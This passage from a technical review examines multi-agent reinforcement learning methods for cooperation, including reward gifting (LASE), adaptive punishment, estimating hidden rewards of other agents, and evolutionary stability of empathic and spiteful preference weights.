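which is above 1/2 whenever S is above −1. If T is at most 1 and S + T is positive, nothing stops p from rising to 1.

The formula also shows that LASE can fail in some stag hunts. If S + T is negative, the change is negative when p is close to 0, so mutual defection is stable. With T = 0.2 and S = −0.8, two agents that both start out cooperating less than about 43 percent of the time learn to defect. An agent that hunts the stag alone loses 0.8, and the other hunter's gift can't make up for that because it comes out of a reward of only 0.2. The claim of full cooperation in stag hunts therefore holds only if the agents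 start out cooperative enough.

Kong and colleagues trained agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.2 and S = −0.2, and the agents cooperated with a probability of about 0.93. They call this consistent with their analysis, though the formula gives 0.83. The agents could see the previous round's moves, which the formula leaves out. The agents may also have underestimated each other's cooperation, which would have made the gifts larger.

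Selfish agents ended up defecting. Agents trained with LOLA, the method of Foerster and colleagues that accounts for how a partner learns, also earned a high total, but LASE converged faster and more steadily. Each result comes from five runs.

### Results in simulated worlds

Kong and colleagues used four simulated worlds, each with its own form of defection:

- In the Coin Game, either agent earns 1 point for any coin, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs the other 2 points. If both take everything, their expected total is 0.
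- In Cleanup, which here has four agents, an agent has to walk to the waste to remove it, which makes cleaning harder than in the version of Hughes and colleagues.
- In the sequential stag hunt, a hare is worth 1 point to one of four agents, and a stag brings 10 points to share among the hunters but takes at least two of them. An agent leaves the game after its first catch.
- In the sequential snowdrift game, four agents each gain 6 points when one of them clears a pile of snow, and the agent that clears it pays 4.

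LASE came close to the highest possible total reward in the stag hunt (20) and the snowdrift game (120). It also avoided general defection in the Coin Game and Cleanup, where selfish agents barely improved. Agents trained directly on the group's total reward did better than LASE in three of the games but not in the stag hunt. There, an agent that caught its prey early didn't share in what the others earned later, so these agents delayed hunting, often until it was too late.

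In two of the worlds, Kong and colleagues then doubled the number of agents to eight and enlarged the maps. The table shows the group's total reward.

| Agents | Cleanup | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|
| LASE | 56.5 | 232.6 |
| Inequity aversion | 20.8 | 227.8 |
| Rewarded for influencing others | 3.5 | 207.5 |
| Learned incentives (LIO) | 1.3 | 20.3 |
| Selfish | 0.1 | 135.0 |

LASE has a large lead in Cleanup but is only 2 percent ahead of inequity aversion in the snowdrift game, where it also falls much further short of the highest possible total than before. The larger game has 12 piles. If each pile is still worth 6 points to each of the 8 agents and clearing it subtracts 4, the maximum is 12 × (8 × 6 − 4) = 528. LASE reached 44 percent of that, which is about the total from clearing five piles.

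LIO is the other method in which agents give each other rewards, but it doesn't deduct them from the giver's own reward. In the snowdrift game, it did far worse than selfish agents. Kong and colleagues point out that somebody has to set the size of LIO's rewards by hand for each environment, so its low scores may be due more to those settings than to learned incentives in general.

The reported gift weights are hard to interpret. With four agents, a weight towards one partner can't exceed 1/3, yet the average for Cleanup is 0.346. The formula in the appendix sums the weights between all pairs of agents. If the reported averages use that formula, an agent in Cleanup gave away less than 9 percent of its reward at a typical step. For the snowdrift game, one table lists 0.234 and another appears to list 0.023.

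### Are gifts a fair wage?

In the Cleanup run that Kong and colleagues describe in detail, one agent did all the cleaning, and only the other three ate apples. The cleaner received the most gifts, which narrowed the gap between its reward and theirs. Kong and colleagues argue that the other three were not free riders, because the group needs both cleaning and harvesting, and the three shared what they earned.

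Kong and colleagues measured fairness with an equality score that is 1 when all agents get the same reward. With gifts counted, LASE scored 0.80 in Cleanup, compared with 0.71 for inequity aversion and 0.50 for agents trained on the group's total reward. Three agents with equal rewards and a fourth with nothing would score 0.75, so one agent can still get far less than the others at a score of 0.80. Selfish agents scored 0.82 because they all got almost nothing, so Kong and colleagues recommend judging equality together with total reward.

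Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, measure fairness only by the reward that the task itself provides. They object to counting gifts because a cleaner whose only income is gifts never receives that reward. The objection is good if a gift is only a number in the training signal, since the cleaner then gets nothing for its work, but not if the reward represents money or food that agents hand over, since a gift then compensates the cleaner as well as a wage would.

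Kim and Sycara's own method gives each agent two goals, its own return and the group's average return. When a change in behaviour would raise one and lower the other, the agent improves whichever is currently lower, but only in ways that do not reduce the other. An agent below the average therefore works to raise its own return, while one above it works to raise the group's average. They prove that, under certain assumptions, all agents' returns converge to the same value. However, the method again compares outcomes, so it cannot distinguish bad luck from exploitation.

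### Self-protection, and who exploits whom

To test whether LASE can tell partners apart, Kong and colleagues placed one LASE agent in Cleanup with three agents that followed fixed rules. One always cleaned, one always went for apples and one acted at random. The cleaner received the largest share of the LASE agent's reward, the random agent less, and the apple picker the least.

The order is right, but it depends on imperfect predictions. If the LASE agent had predicted the cleaner perfectly, the cleaner would have received nothing. The predicting network may have underestimated the cleaner because it learned from the LASE agent's own rewards, which give little reason to clean. In that case, a better predictor could make the agent less generous to its most reliable partner.

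In another test, one LASE agent joined three selfish learners. Its gifts led one of them to start cleaning, so the LASE agent and the other two could pick apples. When Kong and colleagues replaced the LASE agent with one trained on the group's total reward, the group earned about as much, but that agent did all the cleaning and ate nothing. They conclude that LASE is safer because it gets others to cooperate instead of sacrificing itself.

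The Prisoner's Dilemma suggests that this safety can go too far. Suppose a LASE agent meets a selfish learner that gives no gifts. If the learner cooperates, the LASE agent keeps 5q points by defecting and 3q by cooperating. If the learner defects, the LASE agent gets 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so the LASE agent always defects. The selfish learner then gets 1 point by defecting or a gift of 5(1 − q) by cooperating, so it learns to cooperate as long as q is below 0.8.

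At that point, the LASE agent averages 3.4 points a round and its partner averages 1, no more than the partner would get from mutual defection. By the definition used for fixed weights, the LASE agent is the exploiter. Kong and colleagues did not report this pairing, and a partner that remembered past rounds might respond differently. But the calculation shows that an agent can protect itself from exploitation and still exploit others, because its objective doesn't include the partner's losses.

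### What a negative weight would do

LASE withdraws gifts from a harmful partner but never takes anything from it, and it isn't rewarded for the partner's losses. The score can be negative, but Kong and colleagues set negative scores to zero because a negative share would mean collecting reward from the partner, which is difficult if the partner doesn't cooperate.

Keeping the negative scores would not work even if agents could collect the penalties. The score after a defection is −q, so the penalty would be heaviest for a single lapse by a trusted partner and zero for a habitual defector that the agent knew would defect.

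The penalty would also be a share of the victim's reward. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an exploited agent gets 0, so the penalty would be 0. In Kong and colleagues' version, an exploited agent gets −0.2, and a negative share of that is positive, so the exploiter would be rewarded instead of penalized. To work, counter-empathy needs a separate rule for when to punish and by how much.

### Punishment that stops when it fails

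*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with LASE, develops such a rule. A network learns to pick the partner action that would harm the agent most, with a bonus for spreading its choices over several actions. An action counts as defection if the network gives it more than an equal share of the probability. The penalty is proportional to that probability and reaches its full size for the most harmful action. Punishing also reduces the punisher's own reward.

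The agent then checks whether its fines have any effect. It divides time into windows and counts how often the partner defected in each. If defections are still noticeable and have not clearly fallen, it records that window as a failure. The probability of punishing the next defection is

1 − the share of past windows recorded as failures.

The agent always treats the earliest windows as successes, so against a partner that never stops defecting, the probability falls to about 10 percent after ten windows and 1 percent after a hundred. Tang and colleagues observed this decline against a constant defector. An agent without the adjustment kept punishing the defector and losing reward by doing so.

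Five agents play a game in which each can put 1 point into a common fund, which triples the money and shares it equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own point, so it loses 0.4 by contributing. If the other four each fine a defector more than 0.1, the fines exceed this loss and contributing is better. In the experiments, a fine of 0.2 produced full cooperation only when punishing cost at most 0.4, while fines of 0.3 or more produced it at every tested cost up to 1.4.

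In the simulated worlds, the method matched or approached the best possible totals, as LASE had. It scored 119.6 out of 120 in the four-agent snowdrift game and 19.0 in the stag hunt. These totals exclude the fines and what agents lost by imposing them. Replacing the network that recognises defection with an untrained one lowered the scores to 31.8 and almost 0, so the results depend heavily on which actions the agents punish. Removing the adjustment for failed punishment made almost no difference when all the agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting.

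In the simulated worlds, an agent that punished another lost as much reward as the fine took away. An envious agent of Fehr and Schmidt's kind would never punish on those terms, since its λ stays above −1. Tang and colleagues' agents do so because the rule makes them, and they learn only how to act in the game. This settles by design the question of why an agent would punish at a loss when it could leave punishing to others. The designers also set the fines to cancel what an agent could gain by defecting, which they could do only because they knew the game.

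Mistakes do more damage with fines than with gifts. Because the fine depends on how an action compares with the most harmful one available, even a trivial harm can bring the full fine if the partner could have done nothing worse. In a modified stag hunt with two other, more harmful ways to hunt a hare, ordinary hare hunting received a punishment weight of only 0.36 because the alternatives made the same action look milder.

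Giving up on failed punishment also gives a partner a reason to hold out. A partner that ignores the fines for long enough faces almost none afterwards, and an agent that planned ahead could learn to do this. Tang and colleagues tested their method against constant defectors, random agents and ordinary learners, but not against an opponent designed to exploit the adjustment. They also did not compare it with LASE, and they leave open how punishment would work together with rewards for cooperation.

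## Empathy when other agents' rewards are hidden

Almost every utility described so far includes another agent's reward. In a simulation, the designer can pass that number from one agent to another. Outside simulations, an agent can usually see only what others do and what happens to them. LASE doesn't need others' rewards because it judges partners by their effect on its own reward, but an agent that cares how its partner fares needs an estimate of the partner's reward.

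Chen and Wang called their assumption that rewards are visible "a critical obstacle for the use of the empathetic utility in actual systems". They proposed a Bayesian remedy, in which the agent would treat the hidden reward as uncertain, express the empathetic utility as a probability distribution over actions, and update it as partial observations come in. They left this for future work and gave no formulas.

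Uncertainty would also affect the empathy weight under the similarity rule. Suppose an agent with a steady reward of 0.5 knows only that its partner's steady reward lies somewhere between 0 and 1. If it uses its best guess of 0.5, it gets λ = 1, which is full empathy, even though the partner's reward could be anywhere in that range. Averaging λ over all the possible rewards instead gives 0.5.

The proposal also doesn't specify what counts as evidence of another agent's reward. An observer can use the other agent's choices, or the reward the observer would have received in that agent's place.

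### Earlier approaches

*Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) describes an agent that maximised the sum of its own reward and another agent's, although it could not observe the other's reward. It estimated the other agent's values from how often actions occurred in each state. The other agent earned almost as much reward as when the empathic agent had direct access to its values.

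*Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues, 2022) used inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that explains the observed behaviour. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and they may differ in scale, so the inferred reward needs rescaling before an agent can add it to its own.

Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, based guilt on a partner's expectations. Their agent loses

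θ × max(0, φ − partner's payoff),

where φ is the payoff that the agent believes its partner expected and θ is its sensitivity to guilt. In one of their stag hunts, a shared stag is worth 40 to each hunter and a hare is worth 30 if the partner hunts the stag. If both hunt hares, each gets 20, and a failed solo attempt at the stag brings 0. With θ = 200, the agent prefers the stag even against a hare hunter once φ exceeds 20.1. A partner that expects a lot can therefore take 30 points while the guilty agent gets nothing.

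In a grid-world version where the hunters started near the hares, selfish agents learned to hunt hares. Guilt-averse agents learned to hunt the stag together, and learned faster than inequity-averse ones. The agent calculates φ from its partner's payoff table, so the method models hidden beliefs but assumes the rewards are known.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, had each agent estimate what it would have earned in another agent's place:

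1. The agent learns a function f that predicts its own reward r from what it saw (o), what it did (a) and what it saw next (o′). Training minimises the average of (f(o, a, o′) − r)².
2. It applies f to the other agent's observations and action, which gives an estimated reward r̂.
3. It adds the estimates to a fading total, e ← d × e + r̂, as Hughes and colleagues did with true rewards.
4. It puts these totals into a social term. A benevolent agent adds λ times the average of the others' totals, and an inequity-averse agent subtracts the usual penalties for envy and guilt.

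Each agent also stores up to 2,048 experiences in which it was rewarded and keeps training on them. Otherwise, an agent that only cleaned the river would forget the value of an apple and could no longer recognise another agent's gain.

Only the rewards are hidden in this setting. During training, each agent receives all the other agents' observations and actions. This assumption matters little when every agent can see the whole map, since their observations then show the same scene from different positions. It matters more in one of Mohamed and colleagues' examples, cars from different manufacturers, because the manufacturers have no reason to report their cars' objectives and probably little reason to share their camera images.

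A running total covers only the past, so an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even if apples will soon grow for it. An optional look-ahead corrects for this by adding an estimate of future reward:

x = e + (1 − γ)/(1 − d) × γ × V(o′).

V is the observer's critic, which estimates how much reward the observer will collect from a given situation. The discount γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. The fraction puts past and future rewards on the same scale, because an agent that earns r at every step has a fading total of r/(1 − d) and a future value of r/(1 − γ). The critic estimates what the observer would earn from the other agent's position, so it overestimates the other agent's future reward if that agent keeps cleaning while its neighbours eat the apples.

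### In the reward or in the update

Self-Referenced Reward adds the social term to the agent's reward, so the agent learns to collect it like any other reward. Self-Referenced Advantage leaves the reward unchanged and changes how strongly the agent reinforces each action.

In this kind of learning, an action becomes more likely if things then go better than the critic expected, and the advantage measures by how much. The agent can make the same comparison for somebody else. At each step, the other agent did better than expected by

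r̂ + γ × V(its next observation) − V(its current observation).

The agent accumulates these differences into an advantage for each of the others. If it is benevolent, it then weights its own action by

own advantage + λ × average advantage of the others.

The method first standardises the advantages, so this λ is not comparable with the weights in earlier sections. The rule also does not maximise any fixed utility.

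The update works better for benevolence than for inequity aversion. When an inequity-averse agent is ahead, the update only moves weight from its own advantage to that of the poorer agent. It doesn't penalize the agent for being ahead, so the agent has no incentive to give up its lead. Inequity-averse agents using this update never learned to cooperate in Escape Room, the simplest of the three test games.

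### Results in three games

In Escape Room, each of five agents can stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. An agent loses 1 point each time it pulls. If at least three agents pull in the same step, the door opens and every agent standing there earns 10, so the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, with three agents pulling and two at the door. The other games were Clean Up, which has five agents and requires cleaning, and Commons Harvest, which has seven and requires restraint. The table gives averages over eight runs that were not used for tuning. "Poorest" is the return of the agent that earned least.

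| Agents | Escape Room, total | Clean Up, total | Clean Up, poorest | Harvest, total | Harvest, poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 5.4 | 211 | 27.9 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the update | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83.1 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 95.9 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 | 251.5 | 271 | 0.3 |

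Estimates were good enough for Escape Room, where the average of 15.7 and its spread match what seven runs at 17 and one at 7 would give. But success depended on the design. Mohamed and colleagues tried groups of two to twelve agents, and at every size at least one of 16 self-referenced variants reached the best total. With five or more agents, only two or three variants did. Benevolence in the update failed completely with twelve agents, because averaging over more agents weakens the influence of each.

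Benevolent agents whose reward included estimates of others' rewards earned nothing in the five-agent game without the look-ahead. Mohamed and colleagues explain that if agents never reach the open door, they have no reward to recognise in others. This can't be the whole explanation, because inequity-averse agents reached the best total without the look-ahead. The weight on others' rewards, λ, may also have been too small. An agent that joins two others in pulling raises the other four's average reward by 20/4 = 5 and loses 1 itself, so by a rough calculation λ has to exceed 0.2. The tuned value was 0.1, although larger weights may have failed too.

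In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents did better with estimates of other agents' rewards than with the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards make an agent that has just eaten seem far ahead of one that is cleaning, and that a strong guilt penalty then stops the first agent from eating. But only the agents with estimates had the look-ahead, which about doubled their total. Without it, their total would have been lower than that of the agents with true rewards.

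With seven agents, inequity aversion produced 1,069 using estimated rewards without the look-ahead, 1,006 using estimates with it, and 345 using true rewards, so the look-ahead doesn't explain the gap. The estimates had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards, so hiding the rewards can hardly have helped in itself. Differences in the tuned weights and variation between runs are more likely causes, especially as the 95 percent interval around 345 is ±296.

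### Why Commons Harvest was different

In Harvest, where the reward estimates were weakest, benevolent agents did clearly better with true rewards than with estimated ones. To save training time, the reward model used image features that the agent had learned for choosing actions, not for recognising rewards. Fines from the beam also dominated the model's training because it minimises squared errors, so missing one 50-point fine counts as much as missing 2,500 one-point apples.

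Benevolent agents still learned some restraint from the estimates. When one stripped a patch, its critic assigned lower value to the other agents' positions, and the agent became less likely to repeat that action. On average, benevolent agents ate their apples at step 195 of 1,000, compared with step 46 for selfish agents.

The higher total with true rewards did little for most of the group, since one agent took about 560 of the 657 points. In a control that only rescaled each agent's own reward, with no information about the others, the group earned a total of 302 points. The poorest agent in the control earned 31.2, more than the poorest agent got under any of the social preferences in the table.

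Inequity-averse agents that used true rewards ended up fining each other, though results varied greatly between runs. Hughes and colleagues had found that envy preserved the apples in an earlier version of this game. Agents that used estimated rewards avoided this outcome, but Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to a weaker envy penalty in the selected settings, not to the estimates.

### Who did the unpaid work

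In Clean Up, benevolent agents with true rewards split into eaters and cleaners, with the two poorest doing 96 percent of the cleaning. When the update used estimates instead, the two poorest still did 89 percent, though even the poorest now got some apples. Only the inequity-averse agents with estimates and the look-ahead shared the work fairly evenly. Their two poorest members did 51 percent of the cleaning, compared with 40 percent under an equal split, and the group's total was about 12 percent below the highest in the table.

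Hiding the rewards did not produce this fairness. Benevolent agents that used estimates of others' rewards in their own reward, instead of in the update, produced 1,512 and left their poorest member with nothing. Benevolent agents that saw the true rewards had almost exactly the same results.

In Escape Room, the same three agents paid for the lever in every episode while the other two collected 10 points each. To spread the cost, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a record of everyone's average return over past episodes, using estimates for the others. If a is the average amount by which the agent has been ahead of the others, and c is the size of its own average return plus the mean size of theirs, its positive rewards shrink by the fraction

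κ × a/(a + c),

where κ sets the strength of the correction. For an agent that has always left by the door, a is 8.25 and c is 13.25, so the fraction is 0.38κ. With κ = 1, its next exit is worth 6.2 points instead of 10. With κ = 4, leaving again would cost it 5.3 points.

With this record and κ = 1, inequity-averse agents shared the lever in all eight runs, compared with none before. The poorest agent's average return rose from −1 to 1.27, but the total return fell to 77 percent of the maximum. The agents now took on the costly role at different times, but without agreeing on whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever in the first step with a probability of about 35 percent, and exactly three pulled in 18 percent of episodes, as expected if they chose independently. A shared record of true returns did not help the benevolent agents tested with it. The agents seem to need a way to agree on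 turns more than they need better estimates.

### When agents see only part of the map

Mohamed and colleagues also limited each agent's view to the 15 by 15 squares around it. Benevolent agents that learned from estimates of other agents' rewards still earned a total reward of about 1,280 in Clean Up without a memory, and 1,725 with one. When they learned from the true rewards, they earned about 1,900 without a memory and 2,196 with one, but again left one agent with nothing.

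For agents without memory, the total reward fell to zero under inequity aversion with the look-ahead. The look-ahead was the likely cause, because the reward estimates were as accurate as before. Two further tests support this. Removing the look-ahead raised the total to 111, and adding it to agents with true rewards reduced their total from 573 to zero. A critic's estimate of another agent's prospects can be wrong when it is based only on that agent's small window, and an inequity-averse agent then reacts to a gap that does not exist.

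Even here, each agent received the others' windows during training. An agent with only its own window would also have to guess what the others saw, as LASE agents do.

### The projection error

The method recovers another agent's reward only if both agents value the same things equally. Bussmann and colleagues had warned about this limitation. A robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall outlet, but a cat would not, and two people may disagree about whether a food is disgusting or delicious.

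If an event is worth v to the observer and u to the other agent, an intended weight λ acts on the other's real reward like a weight of

λ × v/u.

Mohamed and colleagues tested a mild case in which two of the five Clean Up agents earned 2 points per apple and the others earned 1. A self-referenced agent that earned 1 point therefore gave half the intended weight to the apples of an agent that earned 2, while one that earned 2 gave twice the intended weight to the apples of an agent that earned 1. Self-referenced agents still divided the returns more evenly than agents with true rewards. Under inequity aversion, for example, the poorest agent's return was 224, compared with 117 with true rewards.

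This does not show that projection is harmless. All the agents ate about the same number of apples, so those that valued apples more earned about twice as much, even when the others could see their true rewards. No agent acted on the difference in values, so failing to see it did no harm. Also, v and u had the same sign.

If two agents' rewards for the same thing have opposite signs, intended empathy becomes counter-empathy. Suppose eating liquorice is worth −2 to agent A and 3 to agent B, and B is about to eat some. A, which has an empathy weight of 0.5, can do nothing or give up 0.5 points to take the liquorice away.

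| A's choice | A's own reward | B's real reward | A's estimate of B's reward | Utility A calculates | Utility with B's real reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 0 | 3 | −2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Take it away | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A gives up some of its own reward to take away something B enjoys, just as a spiteful agent with λ = 0.5 × (−2)/3 = −1/3 would. A selfish agent would leave the liquorice alone. A interferes only if its intended weight is above 0.25, so more empathy makes the outcome worse for both. More experience would not help, because A's reward model learns only from A's own rewards and already predicts those correctly.

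### Correcting the estimate

B's behaviour could reveal the mistake, since B keeps choosing liquorice. Senadeera, George and colleagues (2023), in *EMOTE*, combined this kind of evidence with the observer's own values. Their agent learns to alter the scene that the other agent sees until its own best action in the altered scene matches what the other agent did. It might, for example, replace liquorice with chocolate, which it likes. It then evaluates the altered scene with its own value function. Training minimises

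(1 − δ) × mismatch between the actions + δ × change to the scene.

With δ = 1, the agent leaves the scene unchanged and projects its own tastes onto the other agent. A lower δ gives more weight to the other agent's choices.

Inferring another agent's rewards from its choices alone can also produce an estimate with the wrong sign. In one test game, the learning agent could give up 1 point to open a door for another agent that wanted a pellet behind it. The 2022 sympathy model inferred that the other agent slightly disliked this, so the learning agent opened the door less often. In another game, the same model failed to infer that being harmed was bad for the other agent, and the learning agent caused harm about as often as a selfish agent did. EMOTE estimated the harm as strongly negative, and the learning agent caused less of it. But Senadeera and colleagues tested EMOTE only with partners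 whose behaviour was fixed, and it needs a separate network for each partner.

Mohamed and colleagues likewise suggest starting from the agent's own reward model and correcting it from what others do, but have not tested this. Bussmann and colleagues propose letting the other agent signal when something has hurt it badly. In the example, B could protest when A took the liquorice away. Such a signal would correct honest mistakes, but a selfish partner would have a reason to fake it.

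## Which preferences last under selection and in mixed populations

If agents copy whoever scores highest, an empathy weight that lowers its owner's score should disappear. This would probably happen to a large fixed weight in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because a selfish partner defects however much the agent cares about it, as Albarracin and colleagues saw in their unequal pairs. But economists have found other games in which selection favours a positive weight, and some in which it favours a negative one. The outcome depends mainly on how partners react to the weight and whether they can see it.

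### Preferences choose, payoffs select

The usual method is the indirect evolutionary approach, in which individuals inherit their preferences, the preferences determine their strategies, and the strategies determine their evolutionary success (Alger, 2022, *Evolutionarily stable preferences*). Success depends only on material payoff, so an agent with λ = 1 gets utility from its partner's points, but those points don't increase how many copies are made of it. Among artificial agents, inheritance can mean that a designer copies the programs with the highest scores.

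A weight is evolutionarily stable if, when everyone else has it, a rare newcomer with any other weight does worse. If a newcomer does as well against residents as they do against each other, it must do worse against other newcomers than residents do. Under neutral stability, newcomers can't do better than the residents but may do equally well, in which case selection doesn't remove them.

*Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) studies how actions evolve under given empathy weights. It finds that empathy can support cooperation and let materially inferior strategies survive, but leaves open how empathy itself evolves.

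### Bester and Güth's game

In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, Bester and Güth (1994) compared the success of players with different preferences who otherwise act rationally. Their best-known game has two agents that each choose an effort. If x is the agent's own effort and y its partner's, the agent's payoff is

x(ky + m − x),

where m is a positive number. If k is positive, each agent's effort makes the other's more productive, as when two hunters drive game towards each other. If k is negative, each agent's effort makes the other's less productive, as when both hunt the same small herd.

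An agent with weight λ adds λ × y(kx + m − y), its partner's payoff times the weight. It raises its effort until a little more would no longer increase this sum:

ky + m − 2x + λky = 0, or x = (m + k(1 + λ)y)/2.

Its partner follows the same rule, so if the partner's weight is also λ, it changes its effort by

s = k(1 + λ)/2

for each unit that the agent adds. Selection favours the effort that brings the highest material payoff once this reaction is included. Each unit of the partner's effort is worth kx to the agent, so the condition for that effort is

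ky + m − 2x + skx = 0.

The two conditions agree if λy = sx. When everyone has the same weight, x equals y, so λ = s. Solving λ = k(1 + λ)/2 gives the stable weight:

λ = k/(2 − k).

The stable weight is 1/3 at k = 0.5 and −0.2 at k = −0.5. It equals the amount by which a partner's effort changes when the agent puts in one more unit. An agent with this weight acts as though it had accounted for its partner's reaction, even though it treats the partner's effort as given.

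The formula comes from Possajennikov (2000), who extended Bester and Güth's result to spite. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, reports that the formula gives the only evolutionarily stable weight if all agents respond rationally and can see each other's weights. The paper allows k to range from −2 up to, but not including, 1. The stable weight is therefore never below −0.5 (spite) and approaches 1 (empathy) as k does.

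### Drawing effort out of a partner

The table shows an agent's material payoff for m = 1, calculated from these formulas. "Stable weight" means 1/3 in the middle column and −0.2 in the last.

| Agent and partner | k = 0.5 | k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 0.4444 | 0.1600 |
| Agent has the stable weight, partner is selfish | 0.4463 | 0.1607 |
| Agent is selfish, partner has the stable weight | 0.4649 | 0.1558 |
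| Both have the stable weight | 0.4688 | 0.1563 |

At k = 0.5, two selfish agents each put in an effort of 0.667. If one of them instead gives its partner's payoff a weight of 1/3, its effort rises to 0.727. This would lower its own payoff if its partner stayed at 0.667. But the extra effort makes the partner's effort more productive, so the partner raises its effort to 0.682, which more than makes up for the loss.

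At k = −0.5, two selfish agents each put in 0.4. A spiteful agent paired with a selfish one puts in 0.421 because it also values harming its partner, and the partner responds by putting in only 0.395. Compared with two selfish agents, the spiteful agent gains and its partner loses. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe this as exploiting the partner's rationality, because the partner knows what the spiteful agent will do and puts in less.

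Between these two preferences, spite earns more than selfishness whether the partner is selfish or spiteful, but two spiteful agents earn less than two selfish ones. Spite is therefore stable for the same reason as defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Empathy at k = 0.5 also earns more against either kind of partner, but in that case both agents end up better off.

Selection still does not produce the best result for the pair. At k = 0.5, two agents with λ = 1 would each earn 0.5, but a selfish newcomer among such agents would earn 0.51.

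The advantages are also small. An empathic newcomer among selfish agents earns only 0.4 percent more than selfish agents earn with each other, and less than the selfish partner it meets. The partner's gain hardly matters in a large population, where selfish agents nearly always meet each other, but it does matter in a small one. If everyone plays everyone, the empathic newcomer beats the average selfish agent only in a population of at least 13, while a spiteful newcomer at k = −0.5 is ahead even in a group of two. Most of the learning experiments described so far used fewer than 13 agents, so copying the best scorer within such a group would favour spite more than the theory for large populations suggests.

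### When preferences are hidden

The mechanism works only if partners know an agent's weight and react to it. Suppose a selfish newcomer joins a population with λ = 1/3 at k = 0.5, where everyone puts in an effort of 0.75. If its partner can see that it is selfish, the partner cuts its effort to 0.727, and the newcomer earns 0.4649, less than the residents' 0.4688. If its preferences are hidden, the partner keeps putting in 0.75. The newcomer then puts in 0.6875 and earns 0.4727, so selfishness spreads.

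Spite also stops being stable when preferences are hidden. Among agents with λ = −0.2 at k = −0.5, a selfish newcomer earns less than the residents if its preferences are visible (0.1558 against 0.15625) but more if they are hidden (0.1567). In *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, Possajennikov also found that spite is stable for a large set of parameters, but that only selfish preferences are stable when information is incomplete.

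That conclusion depends on how agents meet. It holds in a large population where rare newcomers almost never meet each other. If copies of an agent stay near it, a newcomer may meet its own kind with some probability r. Its average partner then puts in rx + (1 − r)y, where y is the residents' effort. Raising its own effort by one unit raises the average partner's effort by r, even though nobody can see anyone's preferences. The same calculation as before then gives a stable weight of

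λ = r.

With r = 0.25, agents would evolve to value a partner's point a quarter as much as their own. This weight is positive even at k = −0.5, where spite would evolve if preferences were visible and agents met at random.

Agents may also see each other's preferences only some of the time. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) describes a 2007 result by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya that a strict Nash equilibrium, where anyone who deviates alone does worse, can become unstable if agents have any chance, however small, of receiving a signal that fully reveals the other's preferences.

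Suppose that everyone in a population playing the stag hunt hunts hares and earns 3. Newcomers could also hunt hares, except when a signal shows that they have met one of their own kind. Both then hunt the stag and earn 4. The newcomers never earn less than the others and occasionally earn more. Theorists call this strategy a secret handshake.

Pardo shows that the signal's quality matters as well as its frequency. If the signal is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable, no matter how often agents receive it. In the stag hunt, a newcomer loses 3 points by trusting a hare hunter and gains only 1 by trusting another newcomer, so the handshake helps only if it is right more than 75 percent of the time.

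DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents know each other's preferences. They cite results showing that, under certain conditions, players who update their beliefs over repeated interactions learn each other's utility functions. They also acknowledge that players often have an incentive to send false signals. A selfish agent at k = 0.5 would gain by appearing empathic, since its partner would then work harder.

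### Agents that ignore preferences

An agent can see that its partner is spiteful and still refuse to give way, so DiGiovanni and colleagues added agents that put in the same effort whatever partner they meet. With these included, no strategy is evolutionarily stable any longer. At k = 0.5, an agent that always puts in 0.75 in a population of empathic agents earns exactly as much as they do, so selection can't remove it. In a population that always puts in the selfish effort of 0.667, an agent with λ = 1/3 would put in 0.722 and earn 0.4414, less than the residents' 0.4444, because the residents don't respond to its empathy.

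Thinking about each partner also lowers an agent's payoff. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in a single game, however small this loss is, the only stable strategy is a fixed selfish effort of 0.667. Suppose agents that always put in 0.75 avoid the loss and replace the empathic ones. Nobody now reduces their effort when a partner puts in less, so agents that always put in somewhat less than 0.75 earn more and replace them. This continues until everyone puts in 0.667.

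The result can reverse if agents play several games. A fixed-effort agent needs a separate number for each game in which it acts differently, while an agent with an empathy weight can use one λ for all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents over 30 rounds of evolution. They penalized a strategy by 0.00001 for responding to partners and usually by 0.001 or 0.002 for each number it contained. In each round, an agent usually switched to the best response to a randomly chosen member of the population and occasionally to a random strategy.

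When half the games had almost no interaction (k = 0.001), the evolved weight followed the sign and size of k in the other half. It stayed near 0 when that k was between −0.1 and 0.1. The mix of games mattered in less obvious ways:

- With k = 0.5 in half the games and −0.5 in the other half, agents evolved a positive weight.
- With k = −0.75 in some games and 0.05 in the rest, agents became spiteful even when the competitive games were a small minority. Above about 10 percent, adding more of them made little difference.
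- With k = −0.05 in some games and 0.75 in the rest, a small share of strongly cooperative games was likewise enough for empathy.

Because an agent must use the same λ in every game, a few intense interactions can determine how it treats its partners everywhere else. The population was spiteful even in the games with k = 0.05, where a little empathy would have worked better.

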